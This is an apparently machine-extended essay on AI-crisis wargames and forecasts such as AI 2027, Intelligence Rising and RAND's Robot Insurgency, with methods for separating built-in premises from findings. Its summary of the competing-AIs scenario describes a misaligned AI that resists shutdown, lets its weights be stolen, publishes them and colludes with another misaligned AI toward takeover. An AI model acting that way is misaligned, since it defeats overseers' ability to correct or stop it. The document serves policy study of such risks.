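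The same text calls its forecast for 2025 and 2026 much more grounded than the rest, because the forecast for those years mostly extends existing trends. From 2027, AI in the forecast speeds up its own development, and small differences compound. Unfortunately for the exercise, the emergency that players must handle takes place in this less grounded part.

### What happens to a run when the forecast changes?

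The forecasters have since changed their minds in both directions. The milestones in the table differ, so the rows don't form a single series.

| When | The forecasters' view |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI most likely in 2027, with medians from 2028 to 2035 |
| January 2026 | AI that can code autonomously in the early 2030s, superintelligence in 2034 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder by mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) or mid-2030 (Lifland's) |
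| August 2026 | Slightly sooner than in April |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 |

The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports the January revision. It quotes Kokotajlo, who wrote that the group already expected dates later than 2027 at publication and now expected slightly later ones.

The delay did not last. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median date for an automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Both changed their dates partly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than they had expected. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate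 of the task length an automated coder would need to handle with 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) then added two more ways to estimate the date, by extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers and by extrapolating AI companies' revenue. Both gave dates similar to the one based on METR's time horizons.

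The largest surprise came in November. Even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's figures implied for that month. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. This is, roughly, an AI that would let a company do without any human researchers. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, the whole group expected one in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. They also put the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

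None of the reasons Kokotajlo listed in April was a game result, and METR's report was the biggest reason for the change in November. So the process isn't circular, at least on pace, because the games use the forecast but outside measurements determine how it changes.

A game run in June 2025 would have looked out of date in January 2026 and timely again by November, although nobody had replayed it. Only the chance of the game's conditions occurring changed over that time, and the players' actions provided the same evidence throughout.

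Some revisions to the forecast limit what an old run can show. A later takeoff need not change the number of rounds, but a slower one adds rounds. The scenario fits its takeoff into 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in February 2026 that, at 65% of the scenario's pace, it would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, or about six three-month rounds instead of four. The takeoff would also run past the US election of November 2028, so a game at that pace would have to allow for a new president halfway through.

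The political starting point can go out of date too. In the scenario, China's leader begins nationalising the country's AI research in mid-2026 and directs most new chips to one giant site. In August, the AI Futures Project concluded that this had apparently not happened. The scenario was about right that China's best models would be six months behind, but it overestimated security at American companies. The group doubted that those companies could yet keep out criminal hacking syndicates. A game that starts from the scenario's version of 2026 would therefore give the China player too much central control and make it too hard to steal American secrets. Those errors might partly cancel out in a game about the race, but not in one about whether China's companies would obey a treaty.

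The August update also clarified that the forecast's dates now assume development goes as fast as is technically possible. Earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, though some of the forecasters had assumed the opposite. A game needs dates that assume no slowdowns, because its players decide whether to slow down. If the dates already allowed for a pause and the players then agreed on one, the game would count the same pause twice.

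### The inherited premises that critics dispute

The main technical dispute is over how much AI can speed up its own development. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by the scenario's co-author Scott Alexander, describes two bottlenecks that sceptics think would together stretch takeoff over decades. A shortage of computing power could slow AI research, and factory construction and regulation could slow AI's spread through the economy. The scenario's answer to the first is that better researchers get more out of the same chips, and that better algorithms have accounted for about half of AI's progress since 2020.

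A rough formula makes the disagreement clearer. If half of progress comes from algorithms and half from computing power, and AI multiplies the speed of algorithmic progress by m, overall progress speeds up by

(1 + m) / 2

If AI speeds up research fourfold (m = 4), overall progress is 2.5 times as fast, which the scenario's footnotes round to about two. Agent-4 speeds up research 50-fold, which makes overall progress about 25 times as fast. If a shortage of chips for experiments held m to 5, overall progress would be only three times as fast. The scenario's multiplier already includes the time that experiments take, so the dispute with sceptics is about how large m can get. A game that adopts Agent-4's multiplier assumes the scenario's answer to that question from the start.

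Training data could be another limit. Some critics think the scenario gives it too small a role, and the AI Futures Project partly agrees. Its model assumes data improves in proportion to algorithms, and Lifland thinks modelling data properly would probably lengthen the timelines a little.

The premise about OpenBrain's lead affects players more directly. The scenario starts with OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind, which is one to three rounds if each round covers three months. By the time OpenBrain has to decide whether to shut down Agent-4, DeepCent is only two months behind, so pausing for one round would lose OpenBrain the lead. With a 12-month lead, it could pause for three rounds and still be ahead. If most players keep going with a two-month lead, they have shown how people behave when any pause would lose them the lead. They might be far more cautious with a longer one.

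Some readers also take the race with China as the story's main point. *se gyges response to ai 2027* quotes US Vice President JD Vance, who worried that if America paused, China might not, and Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. The response argues that a scenario meant to make such officials take a pause seriously has failed, because only someone already committed to AI safety would see safety as its central lesson. An official who already holds Vance's view may race from the first round of a game. That choice would be useful evidence about how officials think, but it would be a mistake to attribute it to the situation in the game.

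*Thoughts on AI 2027*, from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, praises the scenario but calls for some planning for futures in which AI develops slowly. If governments stop AI short of superintelligence, people will have to keep the peace and deal with climate change without a superintelligence's help. Players get no practice at this in a game that always runs at the scenario's pace.

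### What a story can test without being true

The exercise can be worth running even if the forecast is wrong. Adler's group could reach endings other than the two published ones, and someone can accept the scenario's technology while doubting its politics. The written scenario *an optimistic 2027 timeline* keeps most of the technical assumptions, changes the politics, and arrives at a less bleak future. One writer chose every event in it, so it can't show that such a future is likely, but it weakens the claim that the technical premises alone lead to disaster.

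The AI Futures Project makes a similar case for what it calls scenario scrutiny. A writer takes a policy proposal and tries to write a plausible, concrete story in which the policy makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether every actor is following its incentives. The group considers it "a big red flag" if nobody can write such a story. A policy that passes this test has met a minimum standard but may still be bad.

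The group's best example comes from writing a later scenario of its own, in which it wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before AI could outperform the best programmers. It then realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the technology for doing so did not exist. So it added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology. A robust pause needs a way to check compliance whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2040, but whether developing one requires a crash programme depends on the date.

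A failed test has to be interpreted with the same care. The post finds that laws making AI companies liable for harm would do little to help OpenBrain when it must either risk losing control of Agent-4 or let DeepCent take the lead. But it acknowledges that someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI could reasonably have a different future in mind, where courts still have time to act.

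Suppose that futures resembling *AI 2027* have a 20% chance of happening, and that nobody has examined any other future. If a policy would work in all the futures resembling *AI 2027*, its overall chance of working is between 20% and 100%. If it would fail in all of them, its chance is between zero and 80%. Either result is useful, but neither comes close to settling whether to adopt the policy. Someone also still has to judge whether the policy "works" in the story.

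A game can make this kind of scrutiny harsher, because players who would lose from a policy have a reason to break it. An author who wants a treaty to succeed may have China sign it, but a China player might sign and then build a secret data centre. That would reveal a weakness in the treaty even if the forecast's dates are wrong. If the treaty survives the game, though, that may be only because the China player had just half an hour to think.

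The AI Futures Project thinks the biggest risk of its method may be anchoring, or becoming too attached to one scenario. It cites a finding from psychology that people rate events they can easily imagine as more likely. Levine had a similar worry about RAND's crisis games in 1964. The group's remedy is to write many scenarios with different starting points. Designers of the exercise could also easily measure anchoring by asking players for their median AGI date before and after a run. A shift towards 2027 would be anchoring, since nothing in the game is evidence about when AGI will arrive.

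## Have different premises produced opposite results?

Writing many scenarios helps against anchoring only if someone compares their outcomes, which rarely happens. Most designers write one game and run it repeatedly with different players but the same premises. In a few cases designers or writers have also changed the premises, and some of the results reversed.

### When the cautious government is China's

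One person has played the AI Futures Project's exercise under two unusual premises. In the first game, the US government was much more worried about AI and much more competent than the player expected it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. In the second, "Optimal China", China was the worried and competent government, and it would not accept either an AI takeover or American dominance of AI. The companies, the safety community and Europe behaved roughly as the player would expect in reality.

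The player reported that humans "won easily" in the first game because they managed to pause, and that the AIs won just as easily in the second.

The player attributed the difference to American computing power and influence. If the United States proposes a pause, everyone knows that it could keep racing and would probably win, at some risk of an AI takeover, so China accepts almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. In the first game, China couldn't get economic partners such as Brazil to support its counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. But when China proposes the pause, as in "Optimal China", it has little to offer an American government that is ahead and unworried.

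A small bargaining model makes this explanation more precise. Let w be the chance that the United States wins an unrestrained race, and let u and c be the chances of an AI takeover as the American and Chinese governments see them. Suppose a deal removes the risk of takeover and divides the future between the two countries, and that each cares only about its own share. The United States will accept any share above w(1 − u), and China any share above (1 − w)(1 − c). What remains for them to bargain over is

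w × u + (1 − w) × c

If the United States has a 90% chance of winning and puts the risk of takeover at 50%, while China sees no risk, 45% of the future is left to bargain over. If China sees the 50% risk instead and the United States sees none, only 5% is left. Fear makes a deal much easier when the leading country feels it, because that country has a lot to give up, but hardly helps when only the country that is behind is afraid.

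In the model, even with 5% to bargain over, China could accept a deal that left it with between 5% and 10% of the future. The premises of "Optimal China" ruled out such a deal because China considered American dominance unacceptable. China's second goal may therefore have contributed as much to the talks failing as its shortage of chips.

Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly, for instance by pressing hard for a deal early. If so, the same premises could have produced a different ending. China had little time to try, since the game began about nine months before superintelligence.

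Each game was also run only once. If humans had an even chance under both sets of premises, two runs would split this way a quarter of the time. The ease of both victories makes luck less likely to explain the split, but a single early ruling can make the rest of a game easy. The AI's goals may also have mattered. In "Optimal China" the AI sought power within some ethical limits, and a friendlier AI in the first game would have helped the humans whoever led the talks.

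I find the explanation based on leverage plausible, mainly because it would hold in any negotiation between a strong party and a weak one, so its plausibility depends little on the games. The first game put the pause in the hands of a government that was willing to pursue it and had most of the chips, which comes close to assuming that the pause would succeed. Brazil's refusal is more informative, because no premise required it.

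### The same attack with three possible culprits

RAND's Robot Insurgency produced opposite recommendations without any change to the script. In the first turn, nobody tells the participants who carried out the cyberattack, so they had to consider several culprits. Smith and colleagues report what they favoured in each case:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | China's place in it |
|---|---|---|
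| China | Treat it as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

The number of deaths, the damaged systems and the people in the room were the same in every row, so this is a cleaner comparison than the two AI Futures games, where different players or different dice could explain the result. The pattern also appeared in very different groups. One had 11 current or former officials and no analysts. Another had 11 analysts, nine of them junior, and a single person with government experience.

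However, the participants only said what they would do. There was no Chinese team to answer a threat or reject an offer, and nobody faced the consequences of a wrong guess. The options participants were given may also have increased the contrast. RAND wrote the courses of action that the fictional staff presented and revised them between runs, and in its summary of the first turn, the US government is already considering military options against states implicated in the attack.

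A small difference in belief can reverse a recommendation. Suppose that confronting China when it is innocent would do twice as much harm as cooperating when it is guilty. A group that wants to limit the expected harm should then confront China only if it thinks the chance of guilt is above two-thirds. A group that puts the chance at 60% would cooperate, while a group that puts it at 70%, which could be because its intelligence briefing had one extra line, would confront China.

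Participants also said they would lean towards more aggressive action if they couldn't tell whether further attacks were coming. That uncertainty could push a group towards confrontation even if its view of who was responsible had not changed.

Some recommendations didn't depend on who was behind the attack. Participants called these "no-regret" options: strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. For a government that expects to be unsure who attacked it, these options are more useful than the recommendations that depended on the culprit. They still depend on the kind of attack RAND chose, because isolating data centres would do little against an AI that works by persuading officials.

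The second turn makes the conflict between confrontation and cooperation look less absolute. By then the participants knew that AI agents were responsible, and all four groups wanted international cooperation that included China, preferably through a back channel set up in advance. Participants also asked for ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the crisis. They had thought it impossible to mobilise against China while asking for its help, but a government might be able to combine cooperation with a milder step such as deterrence.

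Another RAND scenario, Cyber Surprise, which Girven lists alongside Robot Insurgency, makes a Chinese capability the source of the danger. Players therefore don't have to work out where the threat came from, the question on which recommendations in Robot Insurgency depended. If players of Cyber Surprise mostly wanted to confront China, that would be poor evidence that American officials are hawkish, because the players had already been told the source of the threat. The two scenarios also describe different crises, so naming China could not explain every difference between their results.

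Smith and colleagues plan a closer comparison in future runs of Robot Insurgency, in which participants may be able to trace the attack quickly or start with better-protected infrastructure. If participants who can trace the attack still hesitate, uncertainty about the attacker was not the main obstacle to acting.

### A changed story with a familiar ending

Writers can also change a scenario's premises without players. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) alters two main assumptions of *AI 2027*. OpenBrain now has two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind, and OpenBrain's misaligned AI, Agent-4, resists being shut down. The dates stay the same, because changing too much at once would make it hard to tell which change caused which result.

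Most of the story then goes differently. Agent-4 expects to be caught, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and covers their tracks. In China it forms an alliance with DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned. After the US president orders it shut down, Agent-4 releases its weights online and offers its services to dozens of governments that fear American dominance. More than a dozen accept. An Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if the United States keeps improving its AI.

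At that point the two misaligned AIs put their chance of taking over at only 10%, so they bargain. Elaris's AI, which is aligned, agrees to a secret division of space that leaves humanity a quarter of it. A public treaty pauses AI development, and the AIs jointly design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce both agreements.

The scenario's author was surprised by how similar this ending was to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the source of the idea for Consensus-1. Two other endings had run into problems, one without Consensus-1 and one in which it protected many nations' interests. The author couldn't tell whether the similarity reflected something about the world or only a lack of imagination.

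There is a reasonable argument for the first possibility. Rivals who would both lose from a war have reason to make a deal, but each would break the deal as soon as it could win alone. So they need an enforcer that neither controls, and if the rivals are AIs, an AI they designed together is an obvious candidate. This argument doesn't depend on how many companies are in the race.

But the author also wrote that the deal could plausibly have collapsed, leading to world war and an attempted takeover. The author chose to have it hold largely because that was easier to model. If the deal had collapsed, the same two changes would have seemed to show that competition between AIs leads to catastrophe.

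Three smaller changes make it even harder to attribute the different outcome to the two main ones. Alignment is slightly easier than in *AI 2027*, the US government reacts somewhat more competently, and AI persuasion plays a larger part. Easier alignment could be decisive, because if Elaris had failed, humanity would have had no AI on its side in the final negotiation. The author, who is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team, admits that this is partly why Elaris succeeds.

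Having more companies helps here too, because one aligned AI is enough to bargain for humanity and each extra company is another chance to get one. The author gave little weight to the risk that competition makes companies less careful, because in *AI 2027* OpenBrain already uses only 3% of its computing power for safety. A writer who started with a more careful OpenBrain might have concluded that competition does more harm than good.

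Kokotajlo, commenting on the scenario, found the sequence of upheaval followed by a grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, but took it seriously because "things like this happen quite often" in the group's exercises. The exercises lend the sequence some support from people who were not writing the story, but they share the scenario's fast takeoff, which, according to its introduction, influences the plot more than the date does. Kokotajlo also conceded that Agent-4's failure to resist was a flaw in the original slowdown ending, a premise that went unnoticed in a widely read forecast until somebody rewrote the story without it.

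### Twenty-four invasions of Taiwan

Military analysts have compared premises much more systematically. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes a wargame about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026, played 24 times at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The same rules decided the outcome of combat in every run. Some were based on history, such as estimates of how many troops China could land, drawn from Normandy, Okinawa and the Falklands. Others were based on weapons data, such as how many ballistic missiles it takes to cover an airport. Most combined the two.

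The designers built a base scenario from the most likely value of each important assumption, then varied the assumptions within what they considered plausible. The University of Navarra's *Conflict in the Strait of Taiwan* lists the five resulting sets of assumptions as base, pessimistic, optimistic, "Taiwan stands alone" and "Ragnarok".

The team played the base scenario three times. Chinese troops landed but struggled to bring in supplies and move inland. American submarines, bombers and fighters crippled the fleet that had carried them, and Taiwan remained autonomous.

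Another 18 runs used pessimistic assumptions, according to The Debrief. In some, the main American long-range cruise missile didn't work against ships, and in others the United States and its allies responded late. China did better in these runs, but its best result was a stalemate. Most runs were moving in favour of Taiwan and its allies, and three (17%) ended in a decisive Chinese defeat.

The result reversed when the United States stayed out. Taiwan News reports that Taiwan could hold out for only about three months in that case before Chinese forces overran it. The base and pessimistic sets account for 21 of the 24 runs, so at most three runs support this reversal. It takes fewer runs to make this result credible, though, because the submarines and bombers that sank the invasion fleet in the base scenario were American.

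Eighteen runs ended without a clear Chinese victory. If China had a 15% chance of winning such a game on average, it would fail 18 times in a row about 5% of the time, so an average chance much above 15% is hard to believe, provided that the rules are right. Three runs of the base scenario alone would be consistent with a chance as high as 63%. The pessimistic runs therefore test whether the base result holds when the defenders have bad luck, and also supply most of the evidence that it wasn't a fluke.

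Because Cancian and colleagues varied so many assumptions, they could identify conditions that the defence needed. Taiwan's ground forces have to hold the line, and its weapons have to be on the island before the war starts. American forces have to join the fighting quickly, use their bases in Japan, and strike the Chinese fleet from a distance and in large numbers. A reader who doubts that Japan would allow the use of those bases knows which part of the conclusion to discount. The two AI Futures runs can't be used to identify such conditions, because nobody can tell which of the differences between them mattered.

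The CSIS study still has premises that it didn't vary. Every run starts with China deciding to invade, and with a bombardment that destroys most of Taiwan's navy and air force within hours. China might choose a blockade instead of an invasion, and *Report Launch* describes a later CSIS game that explored this in 26 runs. Cancian and colleagues also assume that Taiwan resists, and acknowledge that nothing else matters if it surrenders before American forces arrive. INDSR, a Taiwanese defence research institute, points out that all the combat results depend on estimates of how often each weapon destroys its target. An error in those estimates would affect all 24 runs.

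Cancian and colleagues discuss in their report why their results differ from those of the Pentagon's classified wargames. The public can't inspect the rules of the classified games, so outsiders can't trace the difference to a specific premise.

An AI crisis game could copy the structure of this study, but its rules would be worse because its designers would have no record of how often a superintelligence escapes, whereas historians know how many soldiers landed in Normandy.

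### Do the different families of games agree?

No one has played the same AI crisis in several families of games, and the families differ in timing, players and rules all at once, so comparisons between them are rough. Even so, some patterns appear in more than one family, and others reverse from one family to another.

| Result | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project games and stories | Premises that could explain it |
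|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of AI secrets | One of the most common events | China steals two American models in the competing-AIs story | China starts behind, and a stolen model closes the gap |
| Attacks by whoever is losing | Happen in quite a few games, near the end | Missiles in "Optimal China", drones in the competing-AIs story | The winner of the race gains a decisive advantage |
| Number of winners | Often several | One dominant company in *AI 2027* | Size of the starting lead, length of a turn |
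| Treaties | Few, and often broken | Quite common after an upheaval | How a game tests whether countries comply |
| A China that takes safety seriously | Often does well | Loses easily in "Optimal China" | Access to chips, ease of nationalisation |

The contrast between several winners and one may be smaller than it looks, because the two families of games could be modelling the same race with turns of different lengths. In Intelligence Rising, where a turn lasts two years, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that more than one team often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn. *AI 2027* starts with OpenBrain three to nine months ahead. If a company with a nine-month lead is equally likely to finish at any point in a two-year turn, its rival will finish in the same turn 15 times out of 24, or 63% of the time. With a three-month lead, the figure is 88%. Intelligence Rising would record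 two winners in most of these cases, whereas an AI Futures game with three-month rounds would show one company ahead for one to three rounds.

Facilitators can also create extra winners. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' example, several companies build the most advanced AI after a breakthrough becomes public, either because a team released it or because the facilitator introduced it as an independent discovery. In the second case, the tie depends a good deal on the facilitator's decision.

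The results for China seem to conflict more directly. In Intelligence Rising, players portray China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, and when China wins, the safety risks have often fallen as far as they can. In "Optimal China", a careful China lost. Part of the difference comes from the rules. A Chinese team in Intelligence Rising can nationalise its companies fairly easily, while an American team that tries may face an extra check representing opposition in Congress or a legal challenge from the company. China also has up to eight years to benefit from this, compared with nine months in "Optimal China". Neither result is good evidence about whether the real Chinese government would be careful. The Intelligence Rising players were mostly from Europe and the United States and felt less comfortable in Chinese roles, and "Optimal China" instructed the China player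 to be cautious.

The two families may differ on treaties because they check compliance differently. When countries in Intelligence Rising agree to slow down or to develop AI jointly, the facilitator may secretly ask each party whether it will comply or defect. Usually at least one defects. Asking the question makes cheating an obvious option, but a game without that step could end with an apparently successful treaty that somebody would soon have broken. Secret cheating is also a real problem that a game ought to represent, so the rule isn't necessarily a distortion. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say the facilitator makes defection harder when players put more work into verification.

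Three families with very different timescales suggest a more specific finding about cooperation, which is that the groundwork should be done early. In Intelligence Rising, hurried agreements near the end usually fail, and the best outcomes come from trust built over years and treaties with strict verification. In the competing-AIs story, the treaty works only because people had already invested in the technology to check compliance. The RAND participants, who had one week of game time, wanted a back channel to Beijing in place before the crisis. However, all three families assume that AI moves fast once the emergency begins. In a slower crisis, governments could build the back channel and the verification technology during it.

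Theft is the pattern I would trust most, at least as a prediction of what countries will attempt. Players on paper-and-dice teams and writers working alone both concluded that a country that is behind will try to steal from the leader. A model's weights can be copied in reality as well as in the games, so the motive doesn't depend on an invented rule. I would trust the results less on how often theft succeeds, because dice determine that in one family of games and a writer does in the other. Players of Intelligence Rising also tend to have the means of theft ready, since cyber power counts towards victory.

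Attacks by the losing side depend more heavily on a contested premise, that the winner of the race will dominate the world permanently. A country that expects this has reason to bomb its rival's data centres. RAND's Two Moonshots exercise left the question open, and participants disagreed about it. A game that assumes permanent dominance will probably produce more attacks than one that lets players argue about it.

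In almost every game of Intelligence Rising, facilitators gave teams an explicit choice to delay their most advanced AI, and no team ever did so because of imminent safety concerns. This result has no match elsewhere. In the competing-AIs story, by contrast, the US president shuts down the country's most capable AI even though this might give China the lead. The difference may reflect the game's time limit rather than greater realism on the players' part. Players often face the choice on the last turn, when a team that waits may have no later turn in which to win, whereas a president still has time to act after the decision.

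### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Runs of Intelligence Rising share facilitators and core rules, and a simple statistical formula shows how much that can weaken them as evidence. If n runs all share some influences, and the correlation between the results of any two is r, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent runs. With r at 0.2, the 43 games of Intelligence Rising are worth about 4.6 independent ones. However many more the facilitators ran, the total could never reach five, because every new run would share the same influences. Nobody has measured r for these games, and it would differ from one result to another. It is probably high for outcomes that turn on the technology tree and lower for how teams bargain.

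Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures exercise differ in their turns, dice and roles, but both assume that AI advances quickly and focus mainly on a contest between the United States and China. If AI progress were slow, or if the most important developers were spread over ten countries, both games' results on theft, treaties and attacks could be wrong.

The players can also be a shared influence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say their groups came mostly through word of mouth and clustered around people interested in AI strategy and risk. All five of their conference games took place at effective altruism events, and many people in that movement work on dangers from AI. People who have read the same arguments about AI races may act them out in whatever game they join, and the designers of both families know those arguments well.

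Recent RAND exercises change one of these shared premises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. A Dutch cabinet can't nationalise OpenAI or mobilise a fleet in the Taiwan Strait. If its members still asked for the same things as the American participants in Robot Insurgency, such as faster attribution and a way to shut down selected machines, that agreement would be stronger evidence than another American run, because they would have far less power over the companies and countries involved.

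## How can a finding that arose in play be told from one that was assumed?

A Dutch cabinet and an American security committee differ in their players, their powers and their distance from the AI companies. If the two groups disagreed, nobody could tell which difference was responsible. Six tests can help the designers of a single game be more precise, and four of these need no extra runs.

### Before play: list the premises and predict the results

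The easiest test is for the designers to list, before anyone plays, everything that they, the facilitator or a rule will decide in place of the players. After the game, they check each finding against the list. If the list includes "every AI escapes on turn four", the AIs' escape was built into the game and doesn't count as a finding.

A checklist helps, because designers tend to remember the scenario and the dice and forget the rest. CNA's *Wargame Pathologies* (2019), which grew out of discussions between CNA, an American research organisation, and the US Naval War College, divides any wargame into ten elements: objectives, scenario, database, models, rules and procedures, infrastructure, participants, analysis, culture and environment, and audience. In an AI crisis game, the database might hold the number of chips each country owns, and a model might calculate research progress from that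 number. Infrastructure is on the list because it may affect how people play. Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran Intelligence Rising both online and in person, and noticed that players in the same room tended to be more creative. They didn't think this changed the stories that emerged, but it would matter in a study of how inventive governments are.

Nobody can list a premise they haven't noticed, so *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (2017) recommends that an independent board review a game's assumptions, data, design and adjudication. It would also let a game's sponsors play the adversary, but never their own side or the adjudicator. Yet it also advises designers to keep a game as consistent as possible with the sponsor's existing beliefs, provided those beliefs don't drive the play or the analysis. That condition is hard to meet, because a designer who goes along with a sponsor's belief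 that AI will be easy to control has already fixed one of the most important premises.

Designers can also write down, separately, how likely they think each result is. Suppose four designers all give at least 90% to "governments fall behind the companies", and governments then fall behind in all ten runs. The designers have learned very little, and they should look for the rule that made them so confident. If they gave a treaty a 20% chance and seven groups out of ten sign one, they have learned something, although it could be about people or about an unforeseen interaction between two rules.

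Predictions are especially useful when someone senior wants a particular answer. Rubel (2019) warns in *Wargaming for Innovation* that a game designed to validate a concept that leaders favour will do so whether or not the concept has merit. If every designer predicts that the concept will succeed, and none can describe a way for the players to make it fail, they can stop before running the game.

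A result can be predictable even if the designers didn't build it in. Someone who has watched forty groups play can predict that one team will try to steal another's AI, even though the players make that decision themselves.

### After play: find the rule, then look for other choices

Each finding should be tested by imagining the game without the rule that contributed most to it and asking whether the finding would still be likely. In Intelligence Rising, for example, the US government team spends a lot of time worrying about elections, but it would have little reason to do so without the rule that holds one every two turns. This test catches results that a rule produces directly. It can miss results that depend on several rules together or on premises that aren't in the rulebook, such as a facilitator's habit of letting bold plans succeed.

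It also helps to ask whether the players could have changed the result by deciding differently. In the notation Y = f(P, D, C), this means holding the premises P and the dice C fixed and looking for a set of decisions D that gives a different result Y. Designers can do this on paper, or they can save the game at turn three and have a second group continue with the same dice rolls. If no decisions open to the players would have changed the result, the premises and the dice determined it.

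A game's designer can influence players' decisions even when the rules give them a choice. If a game gives a team 100 points for deploying its AI and none for waiting, no team will wait, even though the rules allow it. The result then reflects the scoring more than how people behave.

### Change one premise and play again

The four tests so far rely on someone's judgement about what would have happened. A more direct test is to change one premise, keep the others, and run the game again with new groups.

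Elizabeth Bartels, a game designer at RAND, gave games of this kind a name in a 2020 dissertation, *Building Better Games for National Security Policy Analysis*. As Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise it, Bartels describes four types of game that can inform policy:

- System exploration games draw out how experts think a problem works and how it might develop.
- Alternative conditions games compare different decision-making environments, to find out how the conditions affect what people decide.
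- Innovation games look for new options.
- Evaluation games judge players' actions against a standard.

Hogan and Brennen explain that the scheme classifies games by whether they aim to understand a problem or address it, and by whether research on the problem is at an early or a mature stage. Alternative conditions games are for understanding a problem that people have already studied a little. Designers need to know which condition to vary, which they usually learn only by running a more exploratory game first.

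Suppose an exploratory game suggests that officials won't cooperate with China until they know who carried out a cyberattack. An alternative conditions game could test this by giving half the groups, chosen at random, a report that traces the attack within a day. Everything else would stay the same, including the briefing, the roles and the time allowed. If the groups with the report cooperated much more often, the report would be the likely reason.

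*Adding Shots on Target* (Bartels, 2017) recommends planning for such follow-up work from the start, so that one game produces a hypothesis and later research tests it. RAND did something like this in a series of games about the Baltic states, which compared different players and conditions. *Wargaming as a Methodology* (Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer, 2021) goes further and applies the methods of social science experiments to wargaming, with the International Crisis Wargame as its example.

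Few games are built this way. An article in Lawfare points out that without a control case nobody can be sure what caused an outcome, and that even games in a series usually change too much between runs for a fair comparison. RAND made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs, which improved the discussions but made the runs harder to compare.

Adjudication has to stay the same too, or a difference between facilitators could look like a difference between conditions. Keeping it the same need not limit what players can say. Matlin and colleagues treat the freedom of players and the freedom of adjudicators as separate choices. In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate in any words they like, but fixed rules resolve their moves. An AI crisis game could work the same way, although this would exclude moves that no rule covers.

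Changing one premise while keeping the others fixed shows whether that premise affects the game's outcome. That finding might not hold if the other premises were different.

### Applying the tests to Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a good candidate for an audit because its designers have published a table of recurring trends that lists the game mechanic involved in most of them.

One trend Gruetzemacher and colleagues report is that companies outpaced governments in most games. They say they designed the game so that companies race ahead and create problems for governments unless governments act early, so the lag itself was assumed. But governments could have avoided it by acting early, and it is informative that most didn't. Players on government teams struggled to invent effective regulation, and some were still working on misinformation while companies were trying to automate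 much of the workforce.

Even this result reflects a rule of the game, which gives each team only two policy actions per two-year turn. A government that uses one on an election and the other on China has none left for AI regulation. Real governments, though slow, can pass more than two policies in two years.

This could be studied further with some 2023 games that the designers left out of their analysis. They had added a "Policy Tree" to these games, based on research into how governments could regulate advanced AI. If the tree makes good policies available and governments still fall behind, a lack of ideas can't be the main reason. The comparison would be imperfect because the facilitators noticed that players' knowledge of AI grew over the years, so later groups might do better even without the tree.

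The most striking finding is still that no team chose to delay its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns. No rule forced anyone to deploy, and the decision is more surprising because many players came from backgrounds where people worry about AI safety.

But the rules may have made deploying the sensible choice. Suppose a team thinks its AI has a 70% chance of being safe, that waiting one turn would raise this to 90%, and that it will lose if a rival deploys first. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of a rival deploying during that turn is below about 22%, because 0.78 × 0.9 is roughly 0.7. On the last turn, when waiting can't win the game, a player who wants to win will deploy even if the AI has only a 10% chance of being safe.

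Another observation in the same study supports this explanation. Some groups did pause development before they reached the most advanced AI, and their games often ended better. So players were willing to stop when they had time left. The finding seems to apply to the final step, which teams often reached on the final turn.

A simple alternative conditions game could test whether teams never waited only because they knew which turn was the last. Half the groups would know that the game ends after turn four. For the other half, a die roll after turn four and each later turn would decide whether play continued, so no team could be sure it was facing its last decision. If teams in these groups still never waited, the finding would be much stronger.

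In around a third of the most recent games, China's need for computing power was the main reason for its actions towards Taiwan, which led to an invasion and the seizure of the island's leading chip factories. Most groups playing under similar rules did not reach this outcome, so the premises did not determine it. Players chose to invade, but the premises had made chips scarce and valuable. Chips were so contentious that the designers built a special mechanism for them at one participant's request.

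The designers had also assumed that new chip factories in Arizona would start production in 2026 or 2027, and later expected 2028. With a later start, losing Taiwan would hurt American companies more, which could make an invasion more tempting or make the United States readier to prevent one. "A third" is therefore not the chance of a real invasion. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't say how many games they count as recent, so the figure isn't precise even for the game.

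The same tests give mixed answers for other trends:

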